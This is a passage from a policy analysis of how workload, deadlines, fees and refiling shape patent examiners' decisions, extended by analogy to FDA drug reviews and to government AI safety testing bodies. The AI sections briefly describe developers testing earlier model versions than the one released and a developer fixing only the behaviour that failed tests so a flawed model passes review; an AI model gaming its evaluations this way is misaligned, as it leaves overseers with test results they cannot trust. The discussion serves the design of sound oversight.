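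Frakes and Wasserman attribute this to "shotgun" rejections, which examiners issue when they have fallen behind. For example, an examiner might reject the lure as not new by citing an article that clearly describes something else. The inventor's attorney points out the mistake, and the examiner examines the application properly in the next round. Eventually, examiners approved the last-day applications at nearly the same rate as the others. A shotgun rejection therefore mainly wastes a round, which can delay the decision by months.

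An immediate approval would have earned the examiner more counts, but she could not have taken it back. If Frakes and Wasserman are right, examiners in a hurry prefer a mistake they can correct later.

The researchers acknowledge that the pattern could also arise if examiners do the easy cases first and leave the close calls until the end, then reject them to get more time to think. However, the bunching and the last-day rejections both increased when examiners began working from home. Less supervision should make procrastination worse, but it gives examiners no obvious reason to sort their cases differently.

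In 2011 the patent office began scoring examiners on the average number of days they took per action. The score made up 20 percent of their appraisal, and examiners who scored well received quarterly bonuses of 0.25 to 0.75 percent of salary. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, found that the share of first reviews finished on the last day fell by about half afterward, and that the difference in approval rates between last-day reviews and the rest nearly disappeared.

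To test whether accuracy suffered, the study compared GS-14 examiners with lower grades. GS-14s get credit without waiting for a supervisor's signature, so the reform should have affected them more. Their examinations became shorter compared with those of lower grades, but their decisions agreed with the European office's as often as before, for both approvals and refusals. The test could miss any harm that affected all grades equally.

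This result fits the earlier finding that examiners with fewer hours grant weaker patents. The reform rewarded examiners for starting sooner but did not reduce their hours per application. Pressure to start work promptly seems to do much less harm than pressure to spend less time on it.

### Closing a case with a phone call

Some quick approvals also involve more work than they appear to. An examiner who sees how to fix a claim can call the attorney before her first action and suggest new wording. If the attorney agrees, the examiner writes the change into the approval as an "examiner's amendment". In one case in the thesis, an examiner replaced "which may include" with "selected from" in a claim that listed two types of soap-like chemical. A product could then infringe only if it contained one of them, so the patent covered much less.

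deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021), in *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*, argue that earlier researchers mistook such approvals for rubber stamps. In the thesis version of the study, which covers 4.64 million applications, about a quarter of first-action approvals included an examiner's amendment. Once the researchers separated these out, approvals at the first action no longer rose with experience. They still rose at GS-14, though by less than earlier studies had found.

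These patents did not differ significantly from ones that examiners had approved after a single rejection in how much the claims had narrowed, but the time from first action to decision was more than 50 percent shorter. An examiner's amendment earns the full 2 counts immediately, so in this case the reward for speed encourages a good practice.

Wilson-deGrazia goes too far in concluding that there is no sound evidence for giving examiners more time. The study looks only at first actions, so it does not address most of Frakes and Wasserman's evidence on examination time. How far a claim narrows is also a weak measure of quality, since a narrow claim can still be invalid. The remaining rise is at GS-14, the grade with the least time per application. The study does show that a fast approval can follow a careful examination, so evaluations of examiners should not treat speed alone as a sign of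 poor work.

### The appraisal plan of October 2025

The patent office changed its incentives again at the start of fiscal year 2026. The USPTO's slides list the main differences:

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of output in the appraisal | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of quality | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of handling cases on time | 30% | 10% |
| Output needed for a "fully successful" rating | 95% of target | 100% of target |
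| In-depth quality reviews per examiner per quarter | At least 2 | At least 4 |

An examiner who was just meeting the old standard now has about 5 percent less time per application, which reverses roughly half of the 2019 increase in time. But supervisors now briefly check every first action by examiners with signing authority before it goes out. Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* that some examiners expected quality to fall.

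The plan also limits automatic credit for interviews with applicants to one hour per application, with more if a supervisor agrees. Many patent lawyers feared second interviews would become almost impossible to get. In July 2026 the office said such interviews were still available, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026).

The office raised the output standard and doubled the in-depth reviews on the same day, so it will be hard to separate their effects on quality. In fiscal year 2021, it gave quality more emphasis in appraisals, but GAO found that it never evaluated whether patents improved.

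### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Evidence from outside patents comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which since 1992 has accepted review deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. At the time of the research, it promised to decide 90 percent of new drug applications within ten months. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and his colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, meaning that the FDA withdrew them or gave them a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind.

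The FDA objected immediately. Its deputy director for drug evaluation, Douglas Throckmorton, said that the agency had been unable to confirm the numbers and that its own were "considerably different", according to In Vivo Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008). Carpenter published a correction in July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

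| Share of drugs with a serious safety problem | Original study | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Approved shortly before the deadline | 14% | 15% (of 88 drugs) |
| Approved at other times | 3% | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing many as well. The corrected risk is three times as high for the deadline drugs, down from almost five times. This estimate is based on about 13 problem drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few more errors could change it substantially.

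Even with perfect data, the comparison would not prove that deadlines caused the harm, because nobody assigned drugs at random to early or late approval, and reviewers may take longest over drugs that already worry them. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Carpenter said nobody could point to a single drug and show that two more months would have made the difference. He thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for many more staff.

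Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and linked time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (who was an economist at the FDA) replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that other differences between the drugs and errors in the data undermined the analysis. The bunching is well supported, while the link to safety is plausible but unproven.

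### What AI evaluation bodies count

Unlike patent examiners, AI testers do not earn counts, but the bodies they work for report totals to ministers and the public. The UK's AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models in two years. Its supporters cite the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found. Both figures are worth publishing, but a government that began to judge the institute by them could end up rewarding speed over depth.

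The search calculation used earlier for patents shows why. Suppose an institute can test four models fully or eight models for half as long, and each model has ten flaws. Testers miss 13.5 percent of the flaws in a full test and 36.8 percent in a half-length one.

| | Four full tests | Eight half-length tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 4 | 8 |
| Flaws found | 35 | 51 |
| Flaws missed in each tested model | 1.4 | 3.7 |

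Both totals look better with eight short tests than with four longer ones, although each short test is less reliable. The short tests may still be the right choice, because otherwise four models would not be tested at all. But people may assume that "tested by AISI" means the same thing whether the test was short or long. Reporting the hours spent on each model alongside the totals would help prevent this.

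A launch date also puts a different kind of pressure on AI testers than a quota puts on patent examiners. A hurried examiner can issue a weak rejection and correct it in the next round. An AI tester can keep working after the launch, but by then the public is using the model. In this respect, AI testers are more like FDA reviewers, whose mistakes also reach the public. This comparison is an inference, because no study has measured how launch dates affect AI tests.

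Developers can also change a model late in the process, much as patent applicants rewrite their claims. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model rather than on the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. Outside testers can check this only if they have time to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

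A more useful performance measure would be the share of planned tests that the institute finished on the final version of the model before launch. Ministers could tell from a low figure that testers had too little time or that the model had changed too late. The institute could raise the figure by planning fewer tests, so it would need to record its plan before access begins.

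## Burden of proof, resubmission and fees

Even an examiner with plenty of time and no output target would work under rules that favor applicants. She must write out her reasons for refusing a patent but needs almost none for granting one. A refused applicant can pay to try again as often as she likes. And the patent office collects issue and renewal fees only on the patents it grants. Each of these rules could make the office too generous, but they should help different applicants at different times:

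| Rule | Who should gain most | When the effect should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Only a refusal needs written reasons | Applicants whose flaws take a lot of work to prove | When examiners have few hours per application |
| No rejection is final | Applicants in fields where refused inventors usually try again | When the backlog is growing |
| Only granted patents bring in issue and renewal fees | Applicants who pay full fees and usually renew | When the office is short of money |

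The studies of examiners' promotions dealt with written reasons and time. Frakes and Wasserman also tested the effects of fees and refiling by looking at which applicants gained and when.

### What the office earns from a grant

According to *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), the patent office spent about $4,200 examining an average application in fiscal year 2016 and charged large companies $1,600. Small businesses and nonprofits paid half of that, and the smallest applicants paid a quarter. The office made up most of the difference with issue and renewal fees on granted patents, which brought in about $1.49 billion that year, compared with $880 million from examination fees.

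The office therefore lost $2,600 on a refused application from a large company. A granted one cost as much to examine, but the company would pay another $12,600 in renewal fees if it kept the patent in force for its full term, enough to cover the loss on nearly five applications. A small business would pay only $6,300 for the same renewals.

*Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) uses a change in the law to test whether these sums influence decisions. In 1991 Congress raised patent fees by about 70 percent and made the office almost entirely dependent on them. Fees had previously covered about half of its costs.

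The researchers tested whether grant rates shifted after 1991 in favor of the applicants who bring in the most money. Comparing overall grant rates before and after would prove little, because the quality of applications may have changed too. Suppose the office granted 70 percent of large companies' applications and 65 percent of small companies' before the change, and 73 and 62 percent afterward. The large companies' advantage grew from 5 to 11 points, so the estimated effect is 6 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, as well as any permanent advantage one group has, such as better lawyers.

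After 1991, the grant rate for large organizations rose by 6.4 percentage points relative to the rate for small ones. The researchers also ranked 37 groups of technologies by the share of patents whose owners paid the first renewal fee, from about 62 percent for amusement devices to 94 percent for semiconductors. Grant rates in the top quarter of this ranking rose by 6.8 points relative to the bottom quarter.

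Large organizations had a larger advantage when the office was short of money. The researchers measured the office's finances each year by dividing its income from issue and renewal fees by the net cost of examining the whole backlog. They estimated that the advantage was about 10 points when this ratio was 0.3, but only 1.5 points when it was 0.5. Officials who only wanted a bigger budget would have favored high payers in good years too. The advantage was also smaller before 2004, when Congress often held back part of the fees and the office therefore had less reason to seek extra income.

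The researchers checked several other explanations. Filings by large organizations grew faster than those by small applicants after 1991, which suggests that large organizations had not become choosier about what they filed. The results also did not depend on software and other fields where courts had widened what inventors could patent.

Some doubts remain. The gap opened only several years after the 1991 law. The researchers think the office's strong finances in the early 1990s explain the delay, which is plausible but weakens the link to the law. Renewal fees also arrive years after a grant, so granting more patents does little for the current year's budget. And examiners do not receive the fees themselves. Managers may encourage approvals when money is short, or senior examiners may respond on their own, but the study was not designed to find out which.

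### Applications that come back

If the lure inventor receives a "final" rejection, she can pay for a request for continued examination, which reopens the same application. She can also file a continuation, a new application for the same invention that keeps the original filing date. US law doesn't limit how many of either she can file. Frakes and Wasserman's *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015) reports that repeat filings rose from 11 percent of all applications in fiscal year 1980 to 40 percent in 2012.

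Repeat filings also lose the office money. In fiscal year 2010, a large company paid $810 for a request that cost about $1,700 to process. The easiest way for the office to stop repeat filings is to approve the application, which gives it a motive to approve in order to save work. This differs from the motive created by renewal fees, which is to raise money.

The 2015 study compared technologies in which refused applicants usually try again, such as software, medical devices and genetics, with those in which they more often give up, such as furniture and clothing. Grant rates in the two groups moved in parallel in the early 1990s. The patent office's backlog grew by 14 percent in the first half of the decade and by 114 percent in the second half.

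Between 1994 and 1995, the grant rate in high-refiling technologies rose by about 11 percentage points relative to low-refiling ones. By 2008, the relative increase was 16 points. Examiners also became more generous in the claims they allowed. By 2006, patents in high-refiling technologies had gained about 1.3 more claims than those in low-refiling ones.

Two further results suggest that the office was trying to avoid repeat filings. As grant rates rose in technologies with high refiling, refiling there fell relative to other technologies. The increase in grants was also stronger in technologies with more senior examiners. If better applications explained the increase, junior examiners should have approved more of them as well.

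However, a widening gap in grant rates doesn't show how many of the extra patents were invalid. An 11-point shift in one year is also surprisingly fast for an office that takes years to decide many applications. In 1995, the US patent term changed from 17 years after grant to 20 years after filing, so applicants had their own reasons to behave differently that year.

The effects of refiling and fees are hard to separate because some fields, including many computer technologies, have high rates of both refiling and renewal. When Frakes and Wasserman tested both explanations together, the refiling effect remained, but the fee effect appeared only after 2004, when the office could keep more of its income. The evidence that refiling influences decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that fees do.

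The patent office tried to limit repeat filings in 2007. A federal court blocked the rule just before it was due to take effect, and the office withdrew it in 2009. Frakes and Wasserman have since proposed a similar limit. They would also raise examination fees to cover the full cost of examination, abolish the issue fee and stop using renewal fees to run the office. If fees covered the cost of each examination, a surge in filings would bring in enough money for the office to hire more examiners, provided it could find them. Higher examination fees would be hardest on small inventors, so Frakes and Wasserman would instead use renewal fees to subsidize them.

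### Why an overloaded office may stay overloaded

The economists Bernard Caillaud and Anne Duchêne proposed in *Patent office in innovation policy* (2011) that overload at a patent office can sustain itself. In their mathematical model, companies decide how much to spend on research and whether to apply for patents on weak inventions. The office makes more mistakes when it is congested. Two outcomes are possible. In one, companies invest heavily in research and file only good applications, so examiners have time to catch any bad ones. In the other, companies do less research and file weak applications too, which congests the office and lets more bad patents through.

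The earlier search calculation shows how this could work, with made-up numbers. Suppose an office has 1,800 examination hours a year. Sixty inventors have good inventions and will always apply. Another 60 have flawed inventions. A patent on one of these would be worth $100,000, and applying costs $10,000.

| | Only the good inventors apply | Everyone applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per application | 30 | 15 |
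| Chance that the examiner misses a flaw (k = 0.1) | 5% | 22% |
| Expected value of a flawed application | About $5,000 | About $22,000 |
| Is it worth the $10,000 cost? | No | Yes |

Both situations are stable, because no flawed applicant gains by applying when the others stay away or by staying away when the others apply. Caillaud and Duchêne found that the two outcomes often coexist, which makes policy much less effective. In this example, raising the cost of applying from $10,000 to $20,000 would change nothing in the overloaded office, because a flawed application would still be worth more than it cost.

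To make flawed applications unprofitable, the office would need to spend 23 hours on each application, or about 2,760 hours in total. A 30 percent increase in staff would deter none of the flawed applications, but a 55 percent increase would deter all of them, and the office could then return to its original size. In practice the change would be more gradual, because applicants differ and would not all leave at once. The model gives a reason to hire before a backlog develops rather than after, though it does not prove that the US office is in this position.

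### Leaving mistakes to the courts

Some scholars think granting patents generously does little harm. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Wasserman and Frakes, 2019) describes Mark Lemley's argument that few patents matter economically, so courts can examine those few in detail.

US law presumes that a granted patent is valid, and in 2011 the Supreme Court confirmed that a challenger in court must prove it invalid by clear and convincing evidence. An examiner can refuse an application if she shows that it more likely than not fails a requirement. If she misses a flaw, it is therefore harder for a challenger to rely on that flaw later. A small company may pay for a license to an invalid patent because it can't afford the lawsuit.

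Relying on later correction makes even less sense for an AI model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because no court can undo the attack.

### When the review window closes without a finding

In principle, a safety case reverses the patent rule of approval by default. Drug law is similar in that a company must supply substantial evidence that its drug works, and the drug is not approved automatically if the FDA misses its deadline.

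Suppose an institute has three weeks to check the safety case for the chatbot described earlier. When the time runs out, testers have completed 60 percent of their tests and found nothing serious. Because the developer has not yet shown that the safeguards work and the testers have not shown that they fail, what happens next depends on the law.

*Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States.* The developer can release the chatbot, though this may eventually change in Britain. On 2 December, Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the prime minister had committed to pushing for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. So far, this is only a commitment to seek new safeguards.

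Under the EU AI Act, developers that follow the code of practice promise not to release a model unless its risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves. Developers that do not follow the code must show that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way. Signatories send their report to the AI Office around the time of release, so much of the Office's review takes place after the public has the model. The release goes ahead unless the European Commission justifies a restriction.

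California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but has to prove that the developer broke the disclosure rules or its own framework, not that the model is dangerous. New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped the ban and largely follows California's law.

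*Bills in Congress.* The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing program, but it sets no standard the model must meet. In October 2026 Politico published a different bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block the model. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

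All of these rules would let the developer release the chatbot with 40 percent of the tests unfinished, because none of them requires a reviewer to accept the safety case before release.

The leaked draft would require more of the government than patent law requires of an examiner, who can refuse an application without a judge's permission and has to show only that it probably fails. Under the draft, unfinished tests would not count, because they do not show that a catastrophe is imminent. Even a finding that the filter fails half the time might not meet that standard.

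A reasonable argument for a high bar is that a government that could block models on suspicion might do so for political reasons or hold up useful products for months. But a law could protect developers from this and still give reviewers time to finish testing. For example, it could let reviewers extend the window once, by a fixed number of days, if they list the remaining tests and explain why they matter. The developer would know the latest date the review could end, and reviewers would not have to prove a model dangerous before they finished testing it.

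### Updated models as resubmissions

An AI developer that receives a bad finding can change the model or its safeguards and resubmit it for testing. Reviewers often want this, just as an examiner wants the lure inventor to narrow her claims, but it also creates work. If reviewers treat each version as new, they repeat tests whose results have not changed, but if they check only the reported fix, they may miss new problems it caused.

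Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a mistaken pass. Suppose reviewers have a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in each round, and the developer's changes never fix it. If the rounds are independent, the chance that reviewers miss the flaw at least once in three rounds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Reviewers who remember the earlier rounds should do better. A developer that learns which tests the model failed could raise the chance of a mistaken pass further by fixing only the behavior those tests measure. An institute can reduce both risks by keeping old findings open until someone shows that the problem is gone, and by keeping some of its tests secret.

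Patent examiners must process every repeat filing, so when they are overloaded they can save work by approving early. The British AI institute has no duty to test every update, so if it has too few staff, the likelier result is that some versions go untested, although no study has measured this.

Overload could still weaken the evidence that developers submit. A company that expects a hurried review has less reason to pay for careful tests. This is the mechanism in Caillaud and Duchêne's model, applied to a handful of developers instead of thousands of inventors. The effect is weaker where developers want good evidence anyway, to protect their customers or reputation.

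Developers can also update a model without submitting it again. California requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model. The EU code asks signatories to update their reports when a change seriously undermines their earlier reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. In both cases the developer is the first to judge whether the change is big enough. A list of changes that always require a new or updated report, such as giving the model new tools or removing a filter, would reduce disputes.

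### Who pays for AI reviews

The British and American institutes and the EU AI Office all run on public money, and none of them earns more when a developer releases a model, so they lack the financial incentive that Frakes and Wasserman studied. The patent results are therefore not evidence that these bodies are biased today, but a similar incentive could arise if governments changed how the bodies are funded.

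If governments decide that developers should pay, they could copy parts of the system for drugs. Wasserman (2019) pointed out in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Promoting the Useful Arts*, that the FDA receives no extra fee for approving a drug. Companies pay an annual fee for each approved drug, but the law fixes the total that the agency aims to raise from fees each year, so another approval mainly spreads the same total over more products.

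A fee for each test would avoid rewarding approval, but it might encourage an institute to run many short tests. It would also do little to discourage resubmission. The three-week test by 30 people described earlier takes 3,600 hours, or about $720,000 at $200 an hour, which is a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. An annual levy on the largest developers would pay for staff regardless of the number of tests or their results. The European Commission already charges large online platforms an annual fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act.

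Public funding does not make the institutes fully independent of developers. Where access is voluntary, testers might soften a report to keep that access, much as a patent office might approve an application to protect its income. This is an inference. A legal right of access would remove the temptation.

A levy would also need legal protection from the government that collects it. In 2002 the patent office expected to take in about $1.35 billion in fees, but Congress authorized it to spend only $1.05 billion.

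## Evidence supplied by patent applicants

Much of what a patent examiner reads comes from the applicant. The inventor chooses which earlier inventions to list, and the inventor's attorney words the claims. Both want the patent, so the examiner has to decide how far to rely on what they provide and how much to investigate independently.

### A duty to disclose but not to search

Patent applicants must disclose the prior art they know about, an obligation lawyers call the duty of candor. The duty lasts until the examination ends, according to *The Art of Prior Art Searching*, an article by the law firm MBHB. It covers anything a reasonable examiner would probably consider important, including material that would not defeat the claims. If a court finds that an applicant hid such material to deceive the patent office, it can declare the patent unenforceable.

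This rule can discourage applicants from searching, because they only have to disclose what they know about. If the lure inventor finds an old catalogue with a similar lure, she has to hand it over. MBHB notes that some applicants avoid searching for this reason. But a search can also save her the cost of a hopeless application, or show her how to word her claims so that they don't cover the lure in the catalogue.

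*Prior Art* (2010), a theoretical article, sets out conditions under which inventors have no incentive to search for prior art. In its model, inventors search harder when their research is expensive and when they expect the examiner to search hard. An inventor gains little by not knowing about prior art that the examiner will find anyway.

### Who finds the prior art

Since 2001, researchers have been able to tell whether the applicant or the examiner supplied each document listed on a US patent. Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, counted the documents from each source for every patent granted from 2001 to 2003. Examiners supplied 63 percent of the documents on the average patent, and all of them on 40 percent of patents. These figures imply that examiners supplied about 38 percent of the documents on the remaining patents, so applicants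 who listed anything usually provided most of the list.

Most of the variation came from differences between companies. Foreign applicants and companies that filed many applications left more of the work to examiners, and so did applicants in electronics, communications and computing.

*When Do Applicants Search for Prior Art?* (Sampat, 2010) found that applicants routinely failed to list even their own earlier patents. A company can easily find its own patents, so the difficulty of searching is unlikely to be the main reason. Applicants also supplied more prior art for their more important inventions, even within the same company. Sampat judged importance by how often later patents cited the invention, whether the owner kept paying renewal fees, and how widely the owner sought protection abroad.

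One possible reason is that listing a document helps protect a valuable patent in court. Frakes and Wasserman explain that, under US case law, prior art the patent office never considered is likely to carry more weight against a patent than prior art it considered and rejected. This assumes that examiners read what applicants send them.

In *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013) followed the exchanges between examiners and applicants for a random 1 percent of the patents issued in 2007, or 1,564 patents, to see which documents the examiners relied on. They were surprised to find that examiners "effectively ignore almost all applicant-submitted art" and rely almost entirely on documents they find themselves. If so, an applicant could list a damaging document, hear nothing about it from the examiner, and later argue in court that the office had already considered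 it.

However, every application in the sample became a patent, so the researchers would not have seen cases where a listed document defeated an application entirely. Applicants can also word their claims to avoid the documents they know about, so those documents will seldom defeat the claims. The lure inventor, for example, may have narrowed the claims before filing because of the catalogue. Applicants' lists would then look useless in a study of rejections, even if the duty of candor was working well.

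### Why the lists are so long

In some GAO focus groups, examiners complained that applicants submit large volumes of earlier patents, knowing that nobody will have time to read them all. In the patent office's surveys, examiners also said that applicants do not adequately cite the material that matters. Both complaints can be true, since a list of 300 documents can leave out the most relevant one.

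Patent office officials suggested a more innocent explanation, that applicants fear being accused of hiding something. An owner can lose her patent for leaving out one important document but has little to lose by adding 200 irrelevant ones. ACC Docket, a magazine for companies' in-house lawyers, describes a practice called cross-citing, in which a legal department automatically copies the citations from all of an applicant's related patents. The department does this to reduce risk, without judging whether each document is relevant.

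An honest but nervous applicant may therefore submit much the same list as one who wants to hide a document in a long list. Harsher penalties for omissions would probably make the lists longer.

### The 2024 test of disclosure statements

In 2024 the patent office tested how much these lists contribute, using a research unit of 36 experienced examiners from all of its technology centers. According to GAO, the examiners first submitted 236 survey responses about the lists in their applications. Longer lists did not always take longer to review. Among applications with more than 100 listed documents, reviewing the list took less than an hour for about 29 percent and three to four hours for about 41 percent.

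An examiner who reviews 100 documents in an hour spends 36 seconds on each. Spending four hours on them instead would use nearly a quarter of the time the office allows for a fishing lure application in GAO's example.

From May to July the office compared two ways of using the lists. Some examiners searched for prior art before they looked at the applicant's list. Others read the list only after deciding whether the invention deserved a patent. About 93 percent of the second group left their first office action unchanged after reading the list.

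This result is preliminary, and GAO reported neither the size of each group nor the result for the group that read the list before deciding. With only 36 examiners in the unit, a few people could have changed the percentage noticeably.

The simplest interpretation is that the lists are nearly useless because a competent search already finds anything important in them. That would agree with what Cotropia and colleagues found and would justify letting examiners skim or skip the lists.

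But an examiner who has already made up her mind may be reluctant to change it. Psychologists call this kind of attachment to a starting point anchoring. She has spent hours on her own search, and rewriting the decision would take more time without earning her more counts. So she might read the list mainly to confirm that her decision can stand.

The office could separate these explanations by giving the same application and list to another examiner who has not seen the decision. If she found important documents in the list much more often than the original examiner did, anchoring would be the more likely explanation. The office could also add to the list a document it knew would defeat a claim, and count how many examiners noticed it.

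Neither group read the list before searching, so the test could not show whether reading it improves the search. A good list might teach an examiner the technical terms in an unfamiliar field, even if she never cites any of the listed documents.

The remaining 7 percent may also be valuable. In the earlier search calculation, with k = 0.1 and 40 flawed applications in every 100, the last four hours of a 20-hour search expose flaws in fewer than 3 applications per 100. An examiner who spent those four hours on the list instead and corrected 7 decisions per 100 would have used her time better. But this is true only if the changes were important, and GAO did not report what they were. Some examiners may have only added another document to a rejection they had already written.

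### Claims that cover more than the invention

The applicant also writes the claims that the examiner judges, and can rewrite them after the examiner's first action. In the patent office's surveys from 2021 to 2023, examiners did not believe that applicants were writing clear claims or keeping the number of claims manageable.

Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, estimated how far applicants overclaim and how much of the excess examiners remove. They used records of about 55 million examiner decisions on 20 million claims from 2010 to 2015. They converted the text of each claim into a list of numbers to compare its wording with that of every earlier patented claim. They call the gap between a claim and the most similar earlier one its distance. A claim whose distance is too small is not new enough and should be rejected.

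In their mathematical model, an applicant chooses how much to exaggerate, or "pad", her claims. A padding level of p = 1 describes the invention accurately, and p = 1.1 overstates it by 10 percent. A broader patent earns more, so padding multiplies a claim's value by p. A broader claim is also closer to what already exists, so padding divides that distance by p. The applicant therefore weighs a more valuable patent against a greater risk of rejection and higher legal fees. After each rejection she can give up, or cut the padding of the rejected claims by a fixed proportion and try again.

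The researchers estimated that applicants pad by 8 percent on average, and that the top tenth pad by at least 31 percent. Each round of rejection narrows a claim by 25 percent. Their average claim has a distance of 0.37 before any padding, and a claim needs about 0.5 to pass. Putting these averages together gives a rough picture of what happens to a typical claim:

| Stage | Padding (p) | Distance (0.37 ÷ p) | Far enough from earlier claims? |
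|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description of the invention | 1.00 | 0.37 | No |
| Claim as filed | 1.08 | 0.34 | No |
| After one round of narrowing | 0.81 | 0.46 | No |
| After two rounds of narrowing | 0.61 | 0.61 | Yes |

Exaggeration makes the examiner's job harder, but most claims would fail even if applicants drafted them accurately. Matcham and Schankerman estimated that 83 percent of claims would be too close to earlier ones without any padding. In *How well does patent screening work?*, a podcast about a revised version of the research, Phillips and Schankerman (2026) put the share of initial claims below the threshold at 81 percent.

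After examination, only about 7 percent of granted claims are still too close to earlier ones. They are spread across many patents, so 19 percent of granted patents contain at least one. Most of these claims narrowly miss the threshold. Examiners also fail to grant some valid claims, since about 36 percent of abandoned applications contain at least one.

These estimates treat a claim as valid if its wording is far enough from that of earlier patent claims. To set the threshold, the researchers found the smallest distance at which each examiner had ever granted a claim, then used the strictest examiner's figure. If every examiner were too lenient, the threshold would be too low and the estimates would count some invalid claims as valid. The distances also compare only patent claims, so a lure that appeared in a magazine but never in a patent would not count against a new claim. The 7 percent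 is therefore better evidence of how much examiners narrow claims than of how many claims would survive in court.

Matcham and Schankerman also used the model to predict what would happen if the patent office limited the number of rounds:

| Rounds allowed | Inventors who do not apply | Average padding | Granted patents with an invalid claim | Abandoned applications with a valid claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
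| No limit | 6.3% | 8.0% | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| Three | 27.2% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 49.2% |
| Two | 51.1% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 56.1% |
| One | 79.6% | −2.3% | 0.5% | 91.7% |

With a single round, applicants would describe slightly less than they had invented, and almost no granted patent would contain an invalid claim. The researchers estimated that the net cost of examination errors and delays to society would fall by 45 percent. But four out of five inventors would not apply, and nearly all of the abandoned applications would contain something that deserved a patent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of those inventions people would have developed without patents, which is much harder to estimate than padding.

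High fees would reduce padding less. A $50,000 fee for each extra round would lower average padding only from 8 to 5.9 percent, because many patents are worth more than the fee and an applicant can still drop out after the first rejection without paying.

In the model, examiners' dislike of granting rights that an inventor has not earned restrains applicants' claims the most. When the researchers reduced this motivation to 15 percent of its estimated level, the share of granted patents with an invalid claim rose from 19 to 89 percent. Changing the credits that examiners earn made almost no difference. The model treats credits as a reward and not as a limit on the hours available for searching, so this result is not evidence against giving examiners more time.

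### Whether examiners recognize weak applications

Examiners might grant weak patents because they fail to recognize them, or they might recognize them and grant them anyway because the office's rules favor applicants. Lei and Wright (2009), in *Why Weak Patents?*, tried to distinguish these explanations by looking at how hard examiners searched. As described earlier, European examiners refused applications more often where the US examiner had found more of the available prior art.

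This is the opposite of what would happen if examiners chose at random which applications to search harder. In the earlier search calculation, 20 percent of patents granted after a 10-hour search are flawed, compared with 8 percent after a 20-hour search. European refusals should therefore have been less common after a thorough US search, unless examiners search harder when they already suspect a weakness.

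Other explanations are possible. In fields crowded with similar inventions, examiners find more prior art without trying harder, and the European office also refuses more applications. A European examiner might also have used documents that the American examiner had found. The study covered only inventions that received US patents, so it could not show how often extra searching led to a refusal.

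Frakes and Wasserman found that the additional patents granted by hurried examiners were weaker, which supports the same conclusion. It suggests that examiners approve the strongest applications first and approve doubtful ones only under pressure. If examiners were guessing, the additional patents would be about as good as the rest.

Examiners cannot refuse an application on suspicion alone, so those who already recognize weak applications would gain little from more training in spotting them. They would gain more from extra hours on the applications they doubt.

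### When the examiner's own search adds most

An examiner's search is most valuable when the evidence is public and the applicant has little reason to look for it. This applies to routine inventions from companies that file in bulk, because these companies supply the least prior art. For an important invention, the applicant has probably searched already, so the examiner should gain more from looking where the applicant's list does not cover than from repeating the search.

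Freilich and Meurer (2025), in *Reinventing Patent Prosecution*, argue that the law should place more of this work on applicants, who can usually provide information at the lowest cost. They would require applicants to provide better information about prior art, the invention and what the claims mean. Sampat's finding that companies overlook their own patents supports their argument, since a company that skips such an easy search needs a stronger reason to do it.

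A duty to search could also produce longer lists. The office could limit this by asking each applicant to name the five closest documents and explain how every claim differs from them. An examiner could check five explanations in an hour or two, and a misleading one would be easier to spot than a relevant document in a list of 300.

Even with such a duty, the office could not cut back on its own searches. The model in *Prior Art* implies that inventors search harder when they expect a thorough examiner. If so, an office that relied on applicants' lists and searched less would soon receive worse lists. Patently-O's *Call for Applications* describes another approach the office is trying, a pilot program for 1,600 applications in which applicants can receive automated search results before a human examiner reviews the case. Applicants who receive these results can no longer benefit from not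 having searched.

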